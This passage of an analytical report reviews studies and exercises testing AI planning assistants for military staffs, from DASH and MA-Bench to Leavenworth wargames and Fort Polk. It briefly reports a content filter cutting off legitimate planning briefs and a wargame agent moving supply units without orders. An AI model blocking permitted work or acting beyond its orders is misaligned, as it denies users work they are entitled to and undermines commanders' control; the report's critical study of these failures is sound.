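| **4 minutes for either** | 9.33 min | 4.01 min | 2.3-fold |
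| **4 minutes for human, 10 for AI** | 9.33 min | 10.01 min | none |

The last row is a realistic possibility, because the person checking the software's plan hasn't already thought through much of it, as officers who draft a plan have. Breaking Defense notes that subtle errors like those in DASH-2 are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. The ten-second row is realistic too, for things another program can check, such as fuel and missile ranges. But that program would also have approved the infrared weapon for a cloudy day if it, too, lacked the weather data.

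Once drafting takes seconds, making it faster saves almost no time. If each option takes four minutes to check and 70% are valid, getting a valid plan from the software takes 5.7 minutes on average. Instant drafting would cut that by about one second. Raising the valid share to 90%, as the single correction in DASH-2 would have done for one tool, would cut it by more than a minute.

This is why the viability result in DASH-3 matters more than the speed results. If the humans took 19 minutes for one option and checking again took four, they would need about 48 minutes for a valid plan, (19 + 4)/0.48, and the best tool would need about five, (1 + 4)/0.97. The tool would be about nine times as fast, and half of that lead would come from viability. If the 19 minutes covered three options, the tool would be about four times as fast.

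The formula is generous in assuming that checkers never miss a mistake and that each option has an independent chance of being valid. If checkers missed one invalid option in five, about 8% of the plans they accepted from a tool with 70% validity would be invalid, compared with 0.6% for a tool with 97% validity. And if all 300 options for a target fail to account for clouds, checking more of them won't produce a valid plan.

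### How do language models compare with officers?

The DASH software worked on short problems, with much of its data in spreadsheets. A brigade or joint staff starts from many written documents that are incomplete and partly contradictory. Several studies have given language models tasks closer to a staff's work, but few directly compare the models with officers.

The largest test is MA-Bench, whose grading rubric the previous section described. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave twenty models its ten fictional crises and asked for a mission analysis brief of up to 3,000 words on each. The best model met 62% of the rubric's requirements. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58% of the requirements whose answer was stated in one document, 49% of those that combined several facts and 33% of those that called for a planning judgement. They met 72% of the requirements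 for carrying forward the limits in the order, but only 31% of those for identifying what the commander would need to know before deciding. Giving the models more time to reason made no consistent difference.

Some of the failures came from a content filter rather than poor planning. Claude Fable 5.1's filter cut off mid-sentence every brief the model wrote on one crisis and four of five on another. A staff relying on the model would lose some of its AI support without any enemy action.

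It is unclear whether 62% is a poor result, because the study has no human score to compare it with. Four planners graded briefs for the study but didn't write any, because a brief takes a planning team a week or more. A real staff with one evening to work would also miss some of the rubric's items. In DASH-3, human planners scored 48% on an unfamiliar problem.

Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026) gave ten battle scenarios to three language models and six officers: two new second lieutenants, two captains with about 15 years' service and two colonels with more than 32. The models and officers answered the same questions about each side's strengths, its likely moves and their consequences, and who would win. The researchers removed names, dates and places so that the models couldn't answer by recalling the battles. They conclude that language models can be valuable support for officers,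 but that fully autonomous AI command would be premature.

The earlier version, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025), shows serious weaknesses in the design. The researchers ran every scenario five times per model and analysed only the fifth run, because it was more coherent and complete. They attribute this to practice, but each run began in a new session, and models normally carry nothing over between sessions. Choosing the run that looked best favours the models, since the officers apparently answered only once.

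The scenarios also came from a website for miniature wargames. One is a fictional clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in northern Germany in 1977, so there is no historical outcome to score the answers against, and it isn't surprising that no model recognised it. The study had only two officers at each level, too few to show how the models compare with colonels in general. The models it tested (ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1) are well behind those of late 2026.

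Newer models have done well against a standard meant for senior officers. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) report in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* that three faculty panels gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the college's final oral examination. All four passed without the core course materials. In the first session, on 3 February 2026, ChatGPT earned an A-minus in all three categories after questions on allied strategy, military culture and keeping hostile powers out of the Western Hemisphere. An oral examination is harder to pass with vague answers than a written one, because the examiners can ask follow-up questions. But it tests how well a candidate discusses strategy, and a candidate could do that very well without being able to plan how to move a battalion and its fuel across a ford.

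Tests of detailed tactical plans have had more mixed results. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025), Schroder, Raskin and colleagues adapted a commercial Palantir product to write courses of action (COAs) for a battalion and tested it on scenarios drafted by senior military professionals. It showed promise on some scenarios, but its output was inconsistent and lacked adequate map graphics, which battalions rely on to show where each unit goes.

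Developers of new planning systems often compare them with other software, which is quicker and cheaper than recruiting officers. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) introduced the StarCraft-based planner discussed earlier. According to Doumanas and colleagues, its results in the video game were better than those of earlier learning programs and close to those of expert humans. *IFPV* (2026) presents a system in which several AI agents draft a plan and a simulated enemy attacks it. Mission success was 19.4% higher than when a language model wrote the plan in one step, and operational costs were 41.7% lower. These gains are useful to developers, but a staff deciding whether to adopt such a system would also need to know how the one-step plans compared with its own.

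## What have controlled experiments found about people working with AI advice?

Even a good draft from an AI assistant may not help people decide better, because they may miss its best ideas, accept its mistakes or spend too long reading it. Researchers can measure the overall effect by giving the same task to people with and without the assistant. Assigning people to the two groups at random should roughly even out differences in skill. Researchers can also have everyone work both ways, which removes differences between individuals, but they then need to vary the order because people improve with practice.

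The U.S. Air Force compared human-only with human-machine performance at the end of DASH-2, but most of the published scores measure the software. American tests of planning aids around 2000 and in 2005, and two European studies from 2025, provide more information about the people.

### Planning by hand and by computer

The oldest of these experiments is also the closest to a planning staff's real work. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes a US Army test of a system called ICCES at Fort Leavenworth. Officers devised a course of action (COA) themselves, drew it on a digital map and described it in writing. CADET, the scheduling program discussed earlier, then worked out the COA's routes, timings, supplies and expected losses.

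Eight majors and lieutenant colonels, with 11 to 23 years of service, took part over three days. They spent four hours of the first day learning ICCES, and the researchers then split them into two groups of four with roughly equal tactical and technical skills. On the second day both groups received the same order from a simulated higher headquarters. One group planned by hand and the other with ICCES, and each had to produce three courses of action and a synchronisation matrix for the best one. On the third day the groups swapped methods and planned for a new scenario of similar difficulty.

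The two methods produced similar plans, with roughly the same estimates of friendly losses and time to complete the mission. The officers changed only 10 to 15% of the entries in CADET's matrix, which Rasch and colleagues interpret as agreement with the rest. But users found CADET's matrices hard to follow, so the officers may have left some entries alone because they couldn't easily judge them.

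Rasch and colleagues estimate that such a system could shorten course-of-action (COA) analysis by several hours. Observers timed both groups, but the paper doesn't include the times. The saving came from the detailed scheduling late in the process. Entering the COA into the computer may have taken as long as drawing it by hand.

The researchers say that the experiment had too few repetitions for statistical conclusions and that the group that used ICCES on the third day may have forgotten some of its training. Yet they write in their abstract that the experiment "dispelled concerns" about harm to the creative side of planning, which two planning sessions with the software can't establish. The 2003 article on ICCES by Rasch, Kott and Forbus, *Incorporating AI into military decision making*, is a later account of the same work and shouldn't count as a second result.

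The paper also raises the concern that commanders might come to depend on fragile technology, since officers can still read a punctured map but can't use a punctured computer. One group planned by hand the day after using ICCES, but a single day with a new tool was unlikely to erode skills that officers had built over more than a decade.

### Software in place of a staff

In 2005 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a much better controlled test of RAID, a program that predicted what an enemy would do over the next 30 minutes of a city battle and suggested how to respond. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments in which human players fought each other in an Army simulation. One side had 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles, and the other had 20 small teams of insurgents. The missions included protecting a group of buildings and rescuing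 a downed aircrew.

The friendly commander fought each scenario twice, once with the RAID software and once with a staff of two intelligence and two operations experts. The two games were at least several days apart, and the researchers varied which came first. The five people playing the enemy didn't know whether they were facing the software or the staff, and interviews afterwards confirmed that they couldn't tell. Had they known, they might have changed their tactics or tried harder against the software.

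Commanders scored higher on average with RAID than with a staff of four experienced people, and did better with it in 11 of 18 pairs of games. The number of wins is weak evidence that the software was better, because RAID would come out ahead in at least 11 pairs about 24% of the time even if it and the staff were equally good. Ownby and Kott claim only that there is statistically significant evidence that RAID's predictions were as accurate and effective as the staff's.

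However, both sides could see the location, strength and movement of every unit at all times. A real staff spends much of its effort working out where the enemy is. DARPA planned to cut the initial intelligence to about a quarter in later phases of the programme.

The experiments also compared software with a human staff, so they didn't test whether a staff does better with software than without it. *Kinetic and Cyber* (2015), which looks back on the programme from 2004 to 2008, describes the same arrangement: the commander had human assistants in half the wargames and no human staff in the rest. The experiments therefore showed that software might replace some officers in a narrow task, but they can't show that officers and software together do better than either alone. They also didn't measure how much RAID would have helped an ordinary commander in such a fight, who normally wouldn't have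 had a dedicated staff.

Twenty years later, officers can describe a plan to a language model in ordinary prose, which removes one of the obstacles that ICCES faced. Experimental designs have improved less. The two 2025 studies tested language models on narrower tasks than planning a brigade's attack, and neither included experienced planning officers.

### Searching reports under time pressure

The more encouraging of the two comes from the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested a tool called deepCOM on the kind of work an intelligence section does for mission analysis. They randomly assigned 30 participants from a master's programme in intelligence and security to work with or without the AI. One was excluded for technical reasons, leaving 14 with the AI and 15 without. All were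 serving soldiers aged 20 to 33.

The participants had to brief a military leader on the April 2017 poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun, Syria, and the American missile strike that followed. They had 50 news articles, all containing the words "Syria" and "poison gas". About a third were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing and a third were unrelated to it. Participants spent the first 25 minutes answering questions in a few key points, with at least one source cited for each answer, and the last five judging how likely various statements were to be true.

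With deepCOM, participants could type a whole question and get an answer with its sources. The tool also summarised each paragraph in a sentence and labelled people, places, organisations and times. The control group used the same interface with these functions switched off. They could search by keyword and saw the first words of each paragraph instead of a summary.

Participants earned points for answers that matched those of seven experienced military analysts. The analysts did the same task without AI or a time limit, taking 3 hours and 49 minutes on average.

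The group with AI averaged 18.2 points and the control group 11.5. The spread of scores in each group implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly 2 to 12 points, so the AI probably helped, but it is unclear whether it helped a little or a lot. Nitzl and colleagues sorted the tasks by the kind of answer they required. Adding up their averages for each kind gives the following scores:

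| Answers required | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short and factual** | 7.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| **Longer, mostly factual** | 5.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| **Mainly argument** | 5.7 | 4.1 | 1.6 |

Nitzl and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the three argumentative tasks, and they conclude that the benefit of AI decreases as questions become more complex and ambiguous. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The AI group still scored 40% higher on those tasks, and a study with 29 people could easily fail to confirm a real benefit of that size. Two of the three tasks also came near the end, when both groups were running out of time. The results therefore don't show whether the AI helped with argument.

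The AI group's probability judgements were also closer to the experts', with an average distance of 0.85 on a five-step scale, compared with 1.04 for the other group. This difference was barely statistically significant. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how closely their confidence in these judgements matched the experts'.

deepCOM did badly when the right answer was that there was nothing to find. One question asked which other nations had taken part in the American strike. None had, but the AI search gave a wrong answer, as it did on the study's other trick question. According to Nitzl and colleagues, the language model always finds a passage that could answer the question. They don't report how many participants copied the mistakes. A staff doing mission analysis often needs to notice that nobody has reported on something, such as the state of a riverbank, and a tool with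 this fault could hide the gap.

The study tested only one scenario with a small collection of articles, and it compared AI with keyword search, a fairly weak alternative. One of the four researchers works at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The experiment doesn't support the researchers' inference that AI can save time, which they drew from the experts' longer working time. The researchers gave both groups exactly 30 minutes, while the experts took longer because they had no limit. The AI group gave better answers in the fixed time, but the study didn't test how much sooner it would have finished a task of fixed quality.

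### An assistant that people had to watch

Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) reported a less encouraging result in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*. Most of them work for CAE, a company that makes military simulations, and one works for Dstl, the British defence laboratory behind the Sicily trial. The participants were ten CAE employees with no military experience.

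Each participant guarded a sensitive site in a simulation by directing a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Possible threats appeared on the map, including intruders, attacks and false alarms. The participant sent a unit to investigate each one and then whatever units were needed to resolve it. For example, a suspicious figure near the fence might turn out to be a lost civilian, in which case the right response was to send the guard.

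Each participant did the task four times. In the two low-demand sessions, five threats appeared one after another over ten minutes. In the two high-demand sessions, there were 14 threats, which could overlap. Participants had the AI assistant in one session at each level, and the researchers balanced the order across participants to control for learning.

Three OpenAI models ran the assistant. One spent about two minutes writing an overall plan at the start. Another suggested a next step within about ten seconds whenever the situation changed, and the third answered typed questions. The suggestions appeared as text in a window beside the map. In the sessions without AI, the window stayed on the screen but didn't update.

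| Average result | Low demand, no AI | Low demand, AI | High demand, no AI | High demand, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threats investigated** | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| **Threats resolved** | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| **Time until investigation** | 41 s | 48 s | 73 s | 73 s |
| **Reported workload (0–100)** | 39 | 51 | 66 | 71 |

The assistant didn't measurably improve any of these results. Under high demand, participants with the assistant investigated about nine of the 14 threats, compared with nearly 12 without it. This drop is unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval about 8 to 25 percentage points). The table's other differences between working with and without AI could easily be chance. Price and colleagues describe performance as comparable overall, which fits the threats resolved and the response times but understates the drop in investigations.

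This may have happened because the assistant drew participants' attention away from the map. Eye tracking showed that they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's window, and about a quarter less time watching the map than they did without the assistant. They put only about one specific question to it per session, so they probably spent most of that time reading its suggestions. While reading about one threat, they could easily have missed another that had just appeared.

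The fall in investigations didn't reduce the number of threats resolved, possibly because participants had only one unit of each type. Investigating more threats might have revealed more problems than they had free units to handle. In a real attack, knowing about those problems would still be valuable.

The researchers judged most of the suggestions credible but didn't score their accuracy. Some were plainly wrong. The assistant placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water, and told a user that more armed units were available when there was only one. It also lacked the positions of units and threats, which participants could see on the map, so it couldn't work out which unit was nearest.

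Two features of the experiment could have biased the results in opposite directions. Participants could use the assistant however they liked, to help the researchers find its limits, and probing it may have distracted them more than ordinary use would. The assistant had also read the scenario file and sometimes revealed threats that hadn't appeared yet, but even this possible advantage didn't produce a measurable benefit.

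The participants were ten beginners guarding an imaginary site, so the results may not apply to a brigade staff. The task may also have been too simple to need AI. The models (o1, o1-mini and GPT-4o) are old by late-2026 standards. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but a user would still have to look away from the map to read its advice.

### Why did one assistant help and the other distract?

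The most important difference is probably that deepCOM reduced the amount people had to read, while the CAE assistant increased it. In Munich, participants had 25 minutes for 50 articles, or 30 seconds per article if they read everything. An answer with a source let them skip most of the articles. CAE's participants could already see the threats on the map and short reports in another window, and the assistant gave them more to read.

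The timing of the advice differed too. A soldier using deepCOM asked a question when he needed an answer, and the articles didn't change while he read the answer. The CAE assistant issued new suggestions as events unfolded, often when the user was busy with something else. In a session with 14 overlapping threats, the user may already have acted during the ten seconds the assistant took to produce a suggestion.

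The two tools also had different information. deepCOM could search articles that its users hadn't had time to open, and it matched different spellings of the same Arabic name, which a keyword search could miss. The CAE assistant had less information about the units' positions than the person it was advising.

There was also less room for improvement in the CAE task. With five threats, unaided participants investigated all of them, so no assistant could have raised that score. Price and colleagues note that much the same response, sending a suitable unit and leaving it there, worked for every threat. In Munich, by contrast, the control group missed much of what the experts had found.

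The interface may explain part of the gap. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, deepCOM's users gave it 86. With the assistant, CAE's participants gave their system 72 under low demand and 61.5 under high demand, and they rated it slightly higher without the assistant. Price and colleagues acknowledge that they paid limited attention to the design and that the suggestions were dense blocks of text. Showing a suggested unit and route on the map might have helped more than improving the model. ICCES had a similar problem 25 years earlier. Officers struggled with its enormous matrix, and the researchers recommended an animated display.

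These explanations all fit the results, but the two studies differed in nearly everything, including the people, so comparing them can't show which are correct. A follow-up could test the explanations one at a time, for example by giving CAE's participants advice only when they asked for it. If they investigated as many threats as they did without AI, unrequested advice would be the likely cause.

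The results suggest where an AI planning assistant might help the brigade at the river. On Monday morning its staff has a long order, several annexes and little time, much like the soldiers in Munich. An assistant that finds the ban on artillery fire near the hospital could save an officer an hour of reading. On Tuesday night, when reports are coming in from the ford, the same assistant could distract a watch officer, as CAE's did. Neither study tested anything like the choice between the ford and the main road.

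The participants in these studies were also new to their tools. Munich's participants rarely needed more than five minutes to get used to deepCOM, and CAE's had a short familiarisation session. The results therefore don't measure the aided score. With months of practice, users might learn to ignore unhelpful suggestions, or they might stop checking the suggestions they receive.

### Did Thunderforge make planning teams 36% faster?

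According to a more recent claim in *Media Monitor*, "a leading defense research organization" ran an independent test of planning teams. The teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, and the quality of their work was "equal to or higher than" that of control groups. If this is right, it is the most relevant result in this section, because the test measured both speed and quality for teams doing a real planning step.

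The figure reaches the public through Scale AI, which supplies Thunderforge and uses the figure to promote a booklet on a sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. The underlying test report doesn't appear to be public. Neither the advertisement nor *Media Monitor* names the organisation that ran the test or states that the teams used Thunderforge, although the advertisement promises "real-world results" from that project.

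The claim is also broader in the advertisement than in *Media Monitor*. *Media Monitor* describes a 36% improvement in mission analysis, while the advertised cut is 36% of "strategic and operational planning time". If mission analysis takes four of the brigade staff's 16 hours, cutting it by 36% would save about an hour and 26 minutes, or 9% of the total. To save 36% of the total, the assistant would also have to cut the time for every other step by 36%, including the commander's briefings.

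"36% faster" is ambiguous. A ten-hour mission analysis would take 6.4 hours if teams took 36% less time, or about 7.4 hours if they worked at 1.36 times the speed. The advertisement's wording suggests the first meaning, but the advertisement also overstates the claim by applying it to all of planning.

A planning staff would need several facts before relying on the figure:

- **The teams.** The result could come from three teams or thirty, and from experienced planners or students. If the faster teams were also the more experienced ones, the assistant may have contributed little.
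- **The control groups.** Many officers can now use general chatbots through GenAI.mil. A comparison with teams that had no AI at all would exaggerate what a specialised system adds to current practice.
- **The clock.** The 36% means little unless the measured time includes preparing the data and checking the draft.
- **The grading.** "Equal to or higher" could mean that blinded experts found the work clearly as good, or only that a small test found no significant difference. The second would be much weaker evidence.

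The grading should be the easiest of these to explain, since Scale AI staff helped write the MA-Bench rubric for mission analysis. Listing both groups' rubric scores by type of requirement would show whether the faster teams also missed more of what the commander needed to know.

Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (July 2026), a paper for European readers, argues that the near-term advantage of AI agents in planning lies in wargaming and simulation rather than faster staff work. Staffs often abandon wargaming and simulation in a crisis because they take too long. The contract that DefenseScoop described in 2025 also included automated wargaming of COAs, along with drafting plans and orders. A test of mission analysis doesn't measure the benefit to wargaming and simulation, even if its figures are accurate. *The Agentic Coalition* leaves "operational evidence" to later papers.

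A 36% saving is plausible. Mission analysis involves a lot of reading and drafting, and the Munich study suggests that language models can help people get through documents under time pressure. For now, a planning staff should treat the figure as a supplier's claim that is worth testing. Scale AI's own undated policy brief, *Agentic Warfare*, calls on the Pentagon to build "robust" third-party testing of AI systems. Publishing the report behind the 36% would let others judge at least one such test.

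## What have staff colleges, exercises and operations shown?

Officers at staff colleges, in a combat brigade and in several headquarters have used AI planning assistants for work the laboratory studies left out. Their tasks were more realistic than those in the laboratory, but the comparisons were much looser. People who built or used the tools wrote most of the accounts, and nearly all the numbers measure speed or volume.

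### Mission analysis with two people instead of fourteen

The US Army Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, which trains mid-career officers, ran one of the few side-by-side trials. Thad Weist, an instructor there, and Skyler Kepley, a student, report the results in *Enhancing Mission Analysis*. A staff of 14 students completed a mission analysis by the usual methods in about five hours. Two other students used AI agents to complete the same analysis in two hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products.

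One agent read all the scenario documents and listed tasks, limits, assumptions and risks. A second covered the terrain and the enemy, and a third combined their work into a mission statement and timeline. A fourth made the slides from the other agents' output without seeing the original documents, so it could not catch anything they had left out. The finished brief lacked risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley blame on gaps in the agents' instructions.

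The staff of 14 spent about 70 person-hours, and the pair using AI agents spent four. But the trial changed the size of the team as well as the tools. Fourteen people spend time coordinating, and these 14 were also students learning the process. Two students working without AI would have been a better comparison. The agents would have saved one hour if those two had needed three, and eight if they had needed ten. The staff's time also included half an hour of rehearsal, which the pair's two hours did not.

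Weist and Kepley report that the AI brief scored 60% for equivalence to the human one, where 100% meant an exact match. It scored 90% without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. Weist and Kepley don't say who did the rating, how, or whether the raters knew which brief was which.

An equivalence score can measure how much of one brief also appears in another, so it can help catch omissions such as the missing risk assessments. However, it uses the human brief as the answer key. If neither brief for the bridge attack mentions that the riverbank might be soft, the AI brief loses no points. If only the AI brief mentions this, the two match less well and the score may fall. Weist and Kepley thought the AI's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students', but a scale that stops at "same as the human version" can't record any improvement.

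The 90% figure also excludes the visual slides. If the overall score of 60% is an average across slides, the visual ones must have made up at least a third of the brief, since 90% of two thirds is already 60%. If they scored 30%, the rating for the section on terrain and the enemy, they made up half. At the river, those slides would show the ford, the minefield and the enemy's positions.

### Nine turns of a wargame

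On 12 November 2025, 32 officers at the same college used an AI agent to umpire a wargame about reopening sea routes in the Pacific. They typed each unit's task and location into a spreadsheet. The agent replied with 800 to 1,200 words on what happened, including losses and fuel stocks. The officers corrected it before continuing.

*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Williams, Joyce and colleagues) reports that two groups using AI played nine full turns in under three hours, while parallel groups without AI played one or two. The college's news story, *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026), instead compares the nine turns with an average of about two per exercise day in games that use dice. It is unclear whether each AI group played nine turns or the two played nine in total.

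Williams and colleagues add that hundreds of probabilistic runs inside each turn made the nine turns equivalent to 900. But they list no simulation program among the system's components, and a language model can write a plausible table of probabilities without simulating anything.

The officers with AI identified 40% more risks and branches (alternative paths a plan might take), but this gain was smaller than the increase in turns. If a group without AI found ten in two turns, a group with AI found 14 in nine. Later turns probably reveal fewer new problems, but those problems can still matter. In the sixth turn, which a group that stopped after two might never have reached, the agent flagged a fuel shortage at a staging base that the logistics planners had missed.

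The officers also had to correct the agent repeatedly. They increased the lethality of the enemy's missiles when the agent underestimated it, stopped the agent from moving supply units without orders, and reminded it of the scenario when the conversation became too long for its memory. Their checking sessions lasted 60 to 90 seconds, but reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes. Unless they had read the output beforehand, they could only have checked parts of it.

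Senior observers judged the resulting plans comparable to those of an experienced headquarters, but Williams and colleagues give no rating for the groups without AI. They argue that the system, which several of them built, should become the default at the college.

In another trial at Leavenworth, Weist, Kepley and Musgrove, in *Accelerating Decision-Making*, found that the way officers describe their moves can change who wins. When the staff listed every friendly action in detail, the model's rulings consistently favoured the friendly side. A second agent that received only the main effort and key tasks gave rulings the staff found more realistic. In both Leavenworth wargames, then, the model was sometimes too favourable to the plan under test, which is a serious fault in a tool meant to find out how the plan could fail.

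The staff doubted one of the agent's rulings, in which a friendly battalion of three companies attacked more than five enemy companies and kept 75% of its strength. According to its explanation, the agent had counted the full effect of the supporting aircraft and artillery. The officers had assumed, without noticing, that this support would achieve little. They then reran the turn with weaker support.

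| Air support | Artillery | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective** | Effective | 75% |
| **Marginal** | Effective | 70% |
| **Effective** | Marginal | 65% |
| **Marginal** | Marginal | 55% |

Weist and colleagues conclude that the agent's logic was sound. The four results move in the right direction, but they would also do so if all of them were 20 percentage points too high. Weist and colleagues also don't report rerunning any unchanged case to see whether the answer varied, as AI umpires' rulings did in Epstein's tests. Whether or not the percentages were right, the staff benefited from discovering its hidden assumption about fire support.

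### When do planners turn to the software?

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model in four of its five planning exercises in 2024–25. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), by a teacher and a graduate of the college, draws on student surveys and the vendor's usage data. Students used the tool mostly in the early steps, especially mission analysis, and less as planning went on. Those who kept using it in the later steps reported better answers, but they may have continued because they were already good at using it.

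Students also wanted the tool more when they worked outside their own specialty. An artillery officer playing a logistics planner wanted its help, while students working in their own field often found its answers redundant. In the last and largest exercise, more students had jobs that matched their training, so demand for the tool fell. They also had colleagues to consult, and tended to ask them instead.

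This pattern shows where officers found the tool worth using, not where it improved plans, and Chapa and Cantu state that flawless plans were never the measure of success. An artillery officer probably learns more from an answer about logistics than from one about artillery, but he is also less likely to notice that it is wrong. Chapa and Cantu recommend that teams use AI at set checkpoints, including when they compare courses of action. That would raise usage, but only a test comparing the resulting plans could show whether it improved them.

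### Three orders at Fort Polk

In April 2026 the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division took AI assistants to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where brigades fight a skilled opposing force. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on the brigade's staff, wrote for the Modern War Institute that the staff produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each and left the battalions two thirds of the available time.

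The lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through the plan for 20 minutes while software transcribed him. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's format. Other tools pulled tasks and deadlines from the division's order. The executive officer used one to generate awkward questions for a planning meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

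The captains consider 23 hours much faster than most brigades manage under such pressure, but they give no times for other brigades or for their own without AI. In the U.S. Army's *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*, the division's logistics chief estimates that AI-drafted orders save roughly five days, but she doesn't mention how long the work used to take, which similarly weakens her claim.

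Colonel Ryan Bell, who commanded the brigade, told reporters that the battalions had their defensive plans ready 72 hours early, which gave them time to rehearse and add obstacles. The defence held against three simulated chemical attacks and an attempted breach by robots, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*.

Faster orders may have helped, but the brigade changed much else for this exercise. Bell lists more than 500 drones, new electronic warfare equipment and a new kind of reconnaissance company in the interview transcript in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026). His staff had also spent a year building AI tools and fitting them into its planning, and that practice may have helped as much as the software.

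The AI drafts contained wrong unit names, phase lines in reverse order, invented control measures and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. At the river, an error that large could bring the battalion from the ford to the bridge after sunrise. The section chiefs caught these mistakes, and the captains credit training and discipline for that. But a staff can list only the errors it caught, and nobody reports an independent check of the final orders. Nobody reports how many errors the same officers make when they draft by hand, either. The captains also warn that a staff that can't plan without its tools has become dependent on them.

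Bell's intelligence section used AI to process more than 25,000 drone reports in ten days, or about one every 35 seconds. Few sections could have read them all without AI, so the likely alternative was to ignore many. But the published accounts don't show how often the software missed an important report.

Bell's best-known conclusion is that language models are "not good for developing courses of action" because they don't really understand three-dimensional space. This is an experienced commander's judgement, and it fits the Leavenworth agents' trouble with maps, but the exercise didn't test it. None of the accounts describes a trial in which officers compared courses of action drafted by the AI with their own. The captains write that their plans officer never asked it for any, which they present as a matter of doctrine, because deciding how to fight belongs to the commander and staff.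 DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) quotes Bell as putting AI "where we could control it".

His objection also does not apply equally to every tool. A search program such as the Swedish one works directly with positions and distances. The Army Research Laboratory is still developing COA-GPT. In July 2026 it took the tool to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, with an interface that lets officers draw on a shared map. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) promises planning in seconds but reports no results.

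### Problems behind a tidy plan

Accounts from higher headquarters concern judgement more than speed. In May 2025 the US Army War College tried Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI, in a week-long classified wargame. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan produced movement times without calculating them, reasoned poorly about geography and failed to retain earlier work unless users managed its memory. The contract covered licences but not repairs, so these faults remained.

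Two months later, students on a course for theatre army staffs, which run army operations across a region, used Donovan in a game set in the Pacific. Donovan's first plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, write that the team became fixated on the plan and took 30 minutes to see the flaw. Even then, one player deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the team nearly lost the game as a result.

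In another exercise that July, Army strategists drafted a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor Donovan raised Taiwan, and the lead facilitator had to point out the omission. This shows that a staff and its assistant can overlook the same thing, in which case the assistant's agreement is worth little. Wilcox and Metcalf, who call their evidence anecdotal, also take the omission as evidence that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent. That goes much too far, since the students missed Taiwan too, nothing in the exercise papers mentioned it, and Donovan ran on the ageing GPT-4o.

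Planners at US Forces Japan used language models in planning their headquarters' transformation, as Christopher Denzel, a Marine planner there, describes in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026). They needed to define the headquarters' purpose, which covers military readiness, relations with Japan, and policy. They mostly used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through Maven on classified networks.

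The model quickly produced several coherent accounts of the command's purpose. Each worked by emphasizing one role and playing down the others, so each failed at a different point. After comparing these failures, the planners advised the commander to accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities, rather than keep looking for a single purpose.

Denzel argues that staffs can avoid choosing more easily when orderly drafts take little effort to produce. A plan that gives equal weight to five objectives looks complete even though nobody has decided which to sacrifice when resources run short. He has seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as a substitute for a decision. He suggests showing commanders several drafts and where each breaks down.

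This is one of the few accounts in which AI seems to have changed what a headquarters decided, but it is one planner's view, and no second team worked on the same problem. The staff might have reached the same answer without AI, because its members already knew that the command answered to several authorities. Quick drafts probably helped them get there sooner, because they could discard a framing without losing weeks of work.

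### The war with Iran

The clearest account of staff work in the 2026 war comes from US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, interviewed the command's chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson. He said technical specialists on the operations floor built about 33 apps in the first two weeks. One summarised diplomatic cables that might affect access to bases or airspace. Another took about 15 seconds to give the commander an overview of the past day's movements, including late ones, which used to take four or five people hours.

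The saving is believable, but the command had also moved its data specialists from another building to sit beside the operators. An ordinary dashboard built by the same people might have saved much of the time. Samuelson gives no error rate either, though it would be easy to measure by checking whether each flight was late. The commander, General Randall Reed, claimed somewhat more in DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026), saying such systems helped "speed up the development of options and decisions", but he didn't say whether the options were better.

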